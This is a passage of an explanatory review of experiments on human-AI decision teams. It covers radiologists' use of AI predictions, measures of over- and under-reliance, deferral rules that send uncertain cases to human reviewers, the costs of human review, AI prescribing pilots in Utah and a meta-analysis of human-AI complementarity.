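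People may also learn. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what humans miss, and designing displays that separate new information from old. The house-price experiment described earlier gives some support to the second idea, since highlighting new information helped there. I therefore treat the result as a warning about leaving the human's side of the team unchanged, not as a forecast.

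### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

The best evidence on these mistakes among professionals comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

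The researchers separately varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The radiologists saw the X-ray in all four combinations. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which used only the image to estimate the probability of each medical condition. The radiologists knew this, and before starting they studied 50 example cases with the AI's output.

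Since radiologists differ a lot in skill, the researchers compared each one's performance across conditions, in three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 15 different patients in each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

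The correct answers came from five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. A condition counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories, clouding of the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest.

The AI alone did better than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85 out of a possible 1. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add. But when the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their average performance did not significantly improve, even though their probability estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions. They also took 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the experts' verdict by 4.0%.

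Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI assigned a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it assigned an intermediate one. The predictions also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that a condition was absent. An ideal user of the predictions would not lose accuracy in any of these groups.

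To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their beliefs:

log odds with the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without the AI)

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and measures the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for what she already knows. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists made two mistakes. Their values of b and d were below 1, at 0.26 and 0.88, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

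The first mistake was to give the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition has a 50% chance of being present, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to justify odds of 9 to 1. With b = 0.26, she would move only to odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64%. This wastes information but can't by itself explain the harm, because moving partway in the right direction is still better than not moving.

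The second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own, can lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and she puts the chance at 50% for one patient because of a shadow on the X-ray. The AI, working from the same X-ray, says 30%. Because that is above the 10% base rate, she takes it as evidence for the condition and raises her estimate. But if the AI usually gives more than 30% for a shadow that worries a radiologist, its prediction is a reason to lower her estimate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while an ideal user would have lowered them.

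Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what this second mistake should do in each. A negative number means that the radiologist's probability moved closer to the experts' verdict:

| Predicted effect of treating the AI as independent | Actual change in the gap | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | +0.032 | −0.010 |
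| Wrong direction | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The average gap was 0.22, so these are large effects.

The main finding, that the AI's predictions didn't help radiologists on average, looks solid. It held under several other definitions of the correct answer, and paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. One weakness is that the study measured correctness by agreement with five experts, who could be wrong about the patient. The explanation that radiologists make two mistakes is less certain, because the comparison of belief models was not preregistered and results varied among radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI on average.

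The experiment also supports only part of the model by Amin and colleagues. The doctor in their model counts shared evidence twice but gives the AI full weight, whereas the radiologists in the experiment gave it about a quarter of that weight. The thresholds above show how one mistake can harm a team, but they don't predict results in a radiology department.

A more recent experiment suggests that the belief model may not fit other kinds of advice. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs the probability that people were over 21. After each estimate, participants saw AI advice that read either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could then revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of initial and revised estimates, participants changed their estimates most when the advice contradicted a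 strong belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong belief.

The model used for the radiologists instead implies that probabilities close to 0 or 100% should move relatively little. Two other models fitted the data better. One assumes that people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation. In the other, people move only if their current belief conflicts with the recommendation, and then only part of the way to the nearest belief consistent with it. These participants were not experts, and the AI gave them a label, whereas the radiologists got a probability, so the results don't refute the radiology findings. But Kovach and colleagues show that a developer can't assume people will misuse a simple alert in the same way as a numerical prediction.

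### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual labels for misused advice, over-reliance and under-reliance, can contradict each other. When a team does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little. Yet in studies of such teams, the main problem was often that people accepted wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

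The contradiction comes partly from using two standards. Accepting wrong advice can hurt the team's performance relative to the human alone or to the best the team could achieve, but not relative to the AI alone. A team that does worse than the AI must therefore have rejected too much good advice, even if it also accepted plenty of bad advice.

Guo and colleagues propose looking first at how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which they call the reliance level. They compare the person with three ideal decision-makers:

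- The *baseline* always follows the AI or always follows the human, whichever is better on average.
- The *benchmark* uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.
- The third must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases in which to do so.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the third decision-maker, and it comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. The discrimination loss is the gap between the third decision-maker and the real person, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

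Take Table A, where the AI is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements. The baseline is the AI's 850 correct decisions. If the available information always reveals who is right, the benchmark is the ceiling of 950, so each lost decision is one percent of the difference. The first two people below are those from the earlier examples, and the third never overrides the AI:

| Right overrides | Wrong overrides | How often she follows the AI in disagreements | Team's correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
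|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 870 | 0% | 80% |
| 55 | 60 | 54% | 845 | 15% | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 850 | 100% | 0% |

The person in the top row follows the AI at the ideal rate. Telling her to follow it more often or less often would not help, because all of her loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The person in the bottom row always follows the AI, so all of her loss comes from following it too often.

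These figures depend on how much information we assume the ideal decision-maker has. If she knew only the two answers, she would always follow the AI, so the benchmark would equal the baseline and the person in the top row would outperform the "ideal". Real experiments have a similar problem. When every case is a different piece of text, an estimate of the benchmark can come close to assuming that the text reveals who is right, which makes people's losses look too large. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together, which errs toward understating the losses, and reached the same conclusions.

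They applied the method to three earlier experiments, including the law-school admission task from the study by Bansal and colleagues, where the teams had beaten both of their members but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations, which had not significantly raised accuracy in that study, did not significantly reduce the loss from either source.

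In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal user would have gained little from the people's answers, so the task is a poor test of complementarity. People who were told the AI's accuracy still had a smaller discrimination loss than people who were shown a heatmap of important words, but about the same reliance loss.

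The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first therefore seems to have brought people's rate of agreement with the AI closer to the ideal without helping them recognise its mistakes.

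A developer can reduce the two losses in different ways. If people follow the AI at the wrong rate, the developer can tell them its overall accuracy or make the consequences of errors clearer. If they follow it in the wrong cases, they need information about when it tends to be right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

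Telling good advice from bad is hardest when a person knows little about the subject and has reason to think the AI knows more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias* because people who oversee advanced AI systems may often be in it. They told participants that a chatbot was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". People who know this may look for reasons to agree with the chatbot.

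In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered once on their own and again after questioning GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI chatbot, for as long as they liked. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

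People alone got 55% of the questions right. With the chatbot they got 71% right, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying its direct answers. They got 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong right, but accepted most of its errors, as the researchers feared. The totals imply that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, which put them below the chatbot.

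People were also worse at catching errors than the 72 successes suggest. In 20, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. In 40 others, the participant found contradictions in what it said, pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways, or did both.

Half the participants read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before they began questioning it. This made them less likely to adopt the chatbot's preferred answer, and more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. But reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the others), and it made their stated probabilities less accurate. The chance of a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference either.

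In the second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the internet, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on what to look for. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

In a more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people and a chatbot together outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants did well by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't require skill at judging the model's arguments, and it stops working when the model knows everything the person does.

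### Earning trust or correcting errors

If people reject good advice because they don't trust the AI, a developer might try to make it more trustworthy in their eyes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that this can conflict with correcting people's errors. (The first author is Hasan Amin, not the Saurabh Amin who worked on correlation neglect.)

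In this model, a person follows her own judgement when she feels confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's answer with a probability equal to the share of her confident cases on which the AI agrees with her. Contradicting her confident judgements therefore doesn't change her decisions on those cases, even if the AI is right, and it makes her less likely to accept the AI's answer when she is unsure.

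Suppose she is confident about 600 of the 1,000 decisions and gets 540 of them right, plus 260 of the other 400, for a total of 800. The AI gets 550 and 300 right, for a total of 850, and disagrees with her on 60 of the 600 confident cases. She then accepts its advice 90% of the time when she is unsure, and the team gets 540 + 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 260 = 836 right. If the developer changes the AI so that it always agrees with her on the confident cases, she accepts all its advice on the others, and the team gets 840 right. This change also lowers the AI's own score from 850 to 840, so the developer would still do better to use the original AI without her.

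In practice, the change may also make the AI worse on the cases where she is unsure, because one model has to learn both to imitate her and to do better than her. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that, when these two aims pull a simple model in opposite directions, each further increase in agreement reduces accuracy by a larger amount where the person needs help. They propose training two models instead, one to agree with people on cases where they are confident and one to be right where they are not. The system shows the person the answer of whichever model is more confident.

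The test used photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The human participants were simulated using 4,644 labels that real people had given to 500 of the images. A simulated person alone got 65.1% right.

| How the researchers trained the AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate overall | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
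| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| To maximise the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, showing the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People made worse decisions with the AI trained to agree with them than they did alone. The AI trained to help where people were unsure was the least accurate on its own, but people did better with it than with the AI trained for overall accuracy. So a developer who has to keep a human in the process shouldn't choose an AI just because it is the most accurate on its own.

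These results show what would happen if people behaved as the model says. The simulated people followed its rule for trust, so the experiment can't test whether real people do. Kovach and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since their participants revised their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a confident judgement. (A large revision may still leave the final decision unchanged, as when somebody goes from 5% to 30%.)

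Amin, Yin and Khanna compare ways of training an AI to advise a person who always makes the final decision. In the bottom row of their table, the pair of models got 82.6% right alone, and adding the simulated human lowered this to 75.1%. This suggests that a developer who is free to automate would get more accurate decisions by leaving the human out.

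## Which cases should go to a human, and at what cost?

A developer can often choose which cases a person reviews, rather than having a person review all of them or none. In the running example, the AI alone gets 850 of 1,000 decisions right, and a person who reviews all of them makes 60 right overrides and 40 wrong ones. Suppose each review costs $2 and each extra correct decision is worth $50. Reviewing every case gains 20 × $50 = $1,000 but costs $2,000, so using the AI alone is better.

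Now suppose the AI also reports how certain it is, and the person reviews only the 300 cases where it is least certain. She makes 45 right overrides and 20 wrong ones, a net gain of 25 correct decisions worth $1,250, and her review costs $600. The team gets 875 decisions right, five more than when she reviewed everything, because on the other 700 cases she made 15 right overrides and 20 wrong ones. If each correct decision were worth more, her review of those 700 cases would do more harm, so higher stakes would not justify having her check every case here.

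### The deferral rule

A deferral rule determines which cases the AI decides and which go to a human. For a case with features x, let p(x) be the chance that the AI is right and q(x) the chance that the final decision is right if the person reviews it. Let B be the value of a correct decision over a wrong one, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the case is worth B × p(x) on average, and with review it is worth B × q(x) − c. The developer should therefore send it to the person when

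B × (q(x) − p(x)) > c

The difference q(x) − p(x) is the chance that the human correctly overrides the AI minus the chance that the human wrongly overrides it. If a review costs $2 and a correct decision is worth $50, review is worthwhile only when this difference exceeds 4 percentage points, which means more than 4 net corrections per 100 reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 cases produces only 2 net corrections per 100 reviews, while reviewing the 300 least certain cases produces about 8.

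The rule applies to each case separately, so an average of 8 doesn't show that all 300 reviews are worthwhile. Suppose that the overrides fall like this:

| Cases, starting with the least certain | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Value | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 25 | 8 | $850 | $200 | $650 |
| Second 100 | 13 | 7 | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Third 100 | 7 | 5 | $100 | $200 | −$100 |
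| Other 700 | 15 | 20 | −$250 | $1,400 | −$1,650 |

The developer gains the most by stopping after 200 reviews, which nets her $750 instead of $650. The third hundred would still raise accuracy slightly, but the improvement would be worth less than the reviews cost. The team is worth having only if the $750 covers the fixed costs of recruiting and training the reviewer and building an interface.

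If the person's time is scarce, the developer should rank cases by expected gain per minute. A case with an expected gain of 5 points that takes 2 minutes should come before one with an expected gain of 10 points that takes 10 minutes.

### From rejecting cases to deferring them

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, C. K. Chow (1970) showed that a classifier that can leave cases unanswered should do so whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below a fixed threshold. No other policy makes fewer errors while leaving the same share of cases unanswered.

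Chow's threshold depends on the cost of a refusal relative to that of an error, and the cost of a refusal is the same for every case. This fits a team in which the person is equally accurate on every case. Suppose she is right 80% of the time, her time costs $2 per case, and an error costs $50. A refusal then has an expected cost of $12, which is $2 for her time plus a 20% chance of a $50 error. The AI's own answer has the same expected cost when its chance of error is 24%, so the AI should refuse when it is less than 76% sure.

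But people are often unreliable on the same cases as the AI. Suppose that on 100 blurry scans the AI would get 60 right and a doctor would get 58 right. On 100 other scans, the AI would get 80 right and the doctor would get 95 right, because she can ask those patients about their symptoms. If the developer sends the doctor the cases where the AI is least certain, the doctor will review the blurry scans. The developer will then get two fewer correct decisions and pay for 100 reviews, for a total loss of $300. Sending the other scans instead would gain $550. The AI's uncertainty measures only how much room there is for improvement, so the developer also needs to know whether the doctor would do better than the AI on those cases.

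Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which the AI learns when to pass a case to a person by taking account of that person's errors and biases. If the person's expected loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to Chow's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a way to train the AI's answers and deferrals together. With enough data, their method approaches the best rule. If reviews are free, that rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right.

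These methods need records of both the person's decisions and the right answers. The limit described earlier applies to them when the person relies on information that the records leave out.

### Why a less accurate AI can make a better team

Selecting cases also changes which AI the developer should want. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues study this in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, using the payoff scheme described earlier. A person sees the AI's answer and its confidence. She can accept the answer at no cost or solve the case herself at a cost of λ, and an error loses β:

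| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If she is right with probability a whenever she solves a case, she should accept the AI's answer when its confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

This is the same deferral rule, with B = 1 + β and c = λ, but the person applies it instead of the system. Cases above the threshold form the accept region, and those below it form the solve region. In the main experiments, the person is always right, an error loses 1 and solving a case loses 0.5, so the threshold is 75%. If an error loses 5 instead, the threshold rises to about 92%, and the person solves more cases.

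In the solve region, the person ignores the AI's answer, so its accuracy there contributes nothing to the team. Consider two AIs that each face 1,000 cases, with stated confidence that matches their accuracy:

| | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases (95% right) | 400 | 600 |
| Unsure cases | 600 (70% right) | 400 (50% right) |
| AI's correct answers alone | 800 | 770 |
| Team's payoff from accepted cases | 360 | 540 |
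| Team's payoff from solved cases | 300 | 200 |
| Team's total payoff | 660 | 740 |

The second AI is less accurate, but it works better with a person because she can safely accept its answer on 200 more cases. On the cases where it is no better than a coin toss, she does the work herself, as she would have with the first AI.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tried to build such AIs by training them to maximise the team's expected utility instead of a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Their simulated human always followed the threshold. On a synthetic dataset designed to illustrate the idea, this training lowered a linear model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654.

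On four real datasets, covering consumer lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the training usually raised the expected utility it optimized. But the payoff that the team's decisions would actually have produced fell on all four, for both linear models and small neural networks. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe this as a known problem in machine learning, in which improving one measure of performance can worsen another.

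Their measure of expected utility may explain part of the mismatch. It scores an accepted answer by the probability the AI assigned to the correct answer. With an error penalty of 1, a right answer accepted at 80% confidence scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores −0.6. If the AI is right on 80% of such cases, accepting its answers scores 0.36 on average but actually earns 0.6. Having a human solve the case earns 0.5, so the measure can rank human work higher even where accepting the AI's answer would earn more.

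On the credit-risk data, the most accurate linear model gave the team an expected utility of 0.487, less than the 0.5 the person would earn alone, and the retrained model had low confidence in every case. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues say that such cases raise the question of whether to deploy the AI at all. But decisions made with the original model earned 0.575 on average, so by that measure the team did better than the human alone. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (2020), used a different training objective, and the payoff on the real datasets rose by at most 0.018. The argument that a less accurate AI can make a better team is sound, but these experiments provide little evidence that retraining an AI for this purpose is worth the effort.

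### Choosing between automation and assistance

When the AI passes a case to a person, the developer must also decide how much of the AI's assessment to show. This is hard to plan because the person may misjudge the AI's evidence, make less effort after seeing it, or infer something about the case from the fact that they received it.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) measure a single curve, V(x), instead of modelling all these responses separately. V(x) is how often people classify a case correctly after seeing an AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the answer is "true". If the AI is calibrated, an automated decision is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The developer should automate the case if that probability is higher than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person.

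The curve also shows how much the AI should disclose. If it bends upward (is convex), people do better on average with two precise figures than with one figure that blends them, so the AI should reveal its exact assessment. If it bends downward somewhere, perhaps because people stop trying when the AI sounds sure, a vaguer message may be better.

To predict the results of untried policies, the method needs the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, someone who sees 70% must be equally accurate whether the AI assessed all such cases at 70% or assessed half at 50% and half at 90%.

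Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true. They saw GPT-4o's assessment and could search the web themselves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had no internet access in the experiment. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize.

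People with the AI's help got 73.5% of cases right, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the gap varied widely with the AI's confidence. When the AI put the probability of "true" at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than automation. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by copying the AI. People's accuracy was a roughly convex function of the AI's probability, so the best policy was to automate those confident cases and show people the AI's exact assessment on the rest.

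In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The human time below is an average over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show people the AI's assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, give people no individual assessments on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
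| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and beat AI-assisted people who decided every case by 2.6 points with less than half the labour. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's assessments on the uncertain cases made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because an assessment near 50% contains little information.

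Per 1,000 statements, the policy without individual assessments got about 14 more right than the AI alone and took about four and a half hours of human work. If each additional correct decision is worth $50, the policy is worthwhile when an hour of that work costs less than about $157. Adding the assessments took another hour and seven minutes and gained perhaps two more correct decisions, a difference well within the margin of error.

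The AI's confidence also reduced people's effort. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 50%. The second stage allowed a comparison with people who couldn't see the AI's assessment. When the AI put the probability of "true" above 75%, seeing its assessment made people 10.6 points less likely to say they had consulted an outside source and saved them seven seconds. When the probability was between 25% and 75%, it made them only 2.9 points less likely and saved them one second.

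Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the lost effort made people's own information noticeably worse only where the AI was confident that a statement was false, and that it lowered their chance of being right without the AI by 2.7 points in those cases. Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements people called certainly false, 29% were true. In a model of how people combined their own information with the AI's, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their tendency to give the AI too little weight raised it by only 0.1. Unlike them, the radiologists in the earlier experiment didn't overrate their own readings, and their problem was giving the AI too little weight. It would therefore be risky to apply a curve measured on crowd workers to professionals.

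The predictions for these previously untested policies were within 1.6 points of the measured accuracies. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. This is probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people, which slightly violates the method's assumption.

Because the curve describes people, the developer can reuse it when a better AI arrives. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web access and 5,000 of the statements:

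| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the AI's assessment (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the better model, having a person decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points, and even the best division of cases between people and the AI would raise it only about 0.4 points above the AI alone. These figures leave out the cost of human time. At the prices in the running example, 100 reviews have to produce more than 4 net corrections to be worth their cost. The predicted number is about 5 with GPT-4o and 3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so with the newer model the average review would cost more than it saves. A developer could still send people the few statements to which the AI gives a probability close to 50%, where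 the curve implies about 12 net corrections per 100 reviews.

These gains are small enough that errors in the answer key matter. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that the key's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### A test of dividing cases by confidence

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests a simpler version of deferral on an AI safety task. The paper calls the broader problem "amplified oversight", which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems. Developers train and evaluate AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings become less reliable as the answers get harder to check.

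The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. The researchers also collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence from 475 crowd workers and used the most common rating for each.

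The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the people on 80.6%. The researchers then used the people's verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's alone.

The division worked because the people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the cases that were hard for the AI. On those 280 sentences, the people were 71.3% accurate, about nine points below their overall figure, while the AI was 60.5% accurate, about 27 points below its own. If the people's accuracy had fallen as much as the AI's, sending them those cases would have gained nothing.

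Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would look somewhat smaller on new sentences. But other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

The 1.6-point gain amounts to about 30 extra correct verdicts. At roughly 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences took about 60 hours, or two hours per extra correct verdict. If each one is worth $50 to the developer, it could pay raters up to about $25 an hour.

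The researchers also tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Only one display significantly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. With so many displays, one could reach this level of significance by chance (p = 0.023), but a larger follow-up also gave good results. When the researchers combined several assisted ratings for each sentence, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%.

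Practice may account for some of that increase. The follow-up drew on a pool that included people from the earlier rounds, and its results were compared with first-round ratings. In a later round, unassisted individuals got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, the evidence display made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full output made people less accurate. Dividing the cases by confidence still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. A threshold and display chosen at the start may therefore be out of date once the reviewers have learned the job.

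### Starting with full review

When an AI is new, the developer doesn't yet know how often it errs or how often a reviewer would catch the errors. Early reviews are worth more than the corrections they produce because they also supply data for deciding which cases to send to a human.

A medical pilot in Utah reduces review in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October 2026 that the state had approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI produces a treatment plan. According to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), physician review has three stages:

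| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

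To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Approval in advance can prevent a bad prescription, but it makes every patient wait and takes two physicians' time, which probably costs more than the patient pays. Review afterwards can only limit the harm, which is more acceptable for acne creams than for a drug that could injure somebody with the first dose. Reviewing a 10% sample misses nine out of ten errors, so it is mainly useful for detecting a rise in the error rate. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions in a month and 5% of them were wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the errors.

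Meeting the safety targets at this scale provides limited evidence. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. An AI whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 prescriptions.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. In the running example, the human is right 80% of the time, so an AI that was always right would agree with her on only 80% of cases and fail a 95% target, while an AI that copied all her mistakes would pass. Physicians may well be right about acne more than 80% of the time, but to know whether review adds utility, a developer needs to find out who was right when the AI and the physician disagreed.

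The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company limits the state's commitment to 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. It also forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm caused by the AI's output. This affects the deferral calculation, because a company that has to pay for its errors has a reason to pay for more human review than one that can leave the cost with patients.

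Another Utah pilot sets stricter targets for Legion, a company whose AI handles prescription renewal requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests in advance, and the AI's decisions must match theirs on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a target above 99%, and then random samples each month. The AI must also pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. Regardless of the AI's confidence, these triggers select cases where an error would be unusually harmful, so a review can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to change the decision.

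## What have experiments with humans, AI and teams found?

On average, people in experiments do better with an AI's help than without it, but worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reached this result in October 2026 by pooling 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images:

| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' g) | 95% interval | Measured effects | Experiments |
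|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone (augmentation) | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 1,955 | 451 |
| Team against the better of human and AI (complementarity) | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 171 | 54 |

Hedges' g puts results from different scales, such as accuracy, essay quality and speed, on a common one. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within the groups. A small correction allows for the fact that small samples exaggerate this ratio. (With ten people in each group, it shrinks g by about 4%.)

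In the example of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the human alone gets 800 right and the AI alone gets 850. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100, a team that averages 830 has a g of about 0.3 against the human and −0.2 against the AI. If the standard deviation were 50, the same team would have a g of about 0.6 against the human and −0.4 against the AI. So a developer can't convert a g of −0.35 into a number of errors without knowing how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that about 70% of assisted people score higher than the average unassisted person.

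### How AI agents gathered the studies

To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and in English, and had to describe an experiment that measured how well people did a task with and without generative AI. The experiment didn't have to measure how well the AI did alone, so the complementarity average covers only 54 experiments.

AI agents did almost all of the work. The researchers began with two databases and the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews. Agents then followed citations to and from every qualifying paper, which produced 15,495 records. One OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, GPT-6 Astra, read those in full, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. The agents repeat this process on a schedule, so the figures on the project's website will diverge from the October ones.

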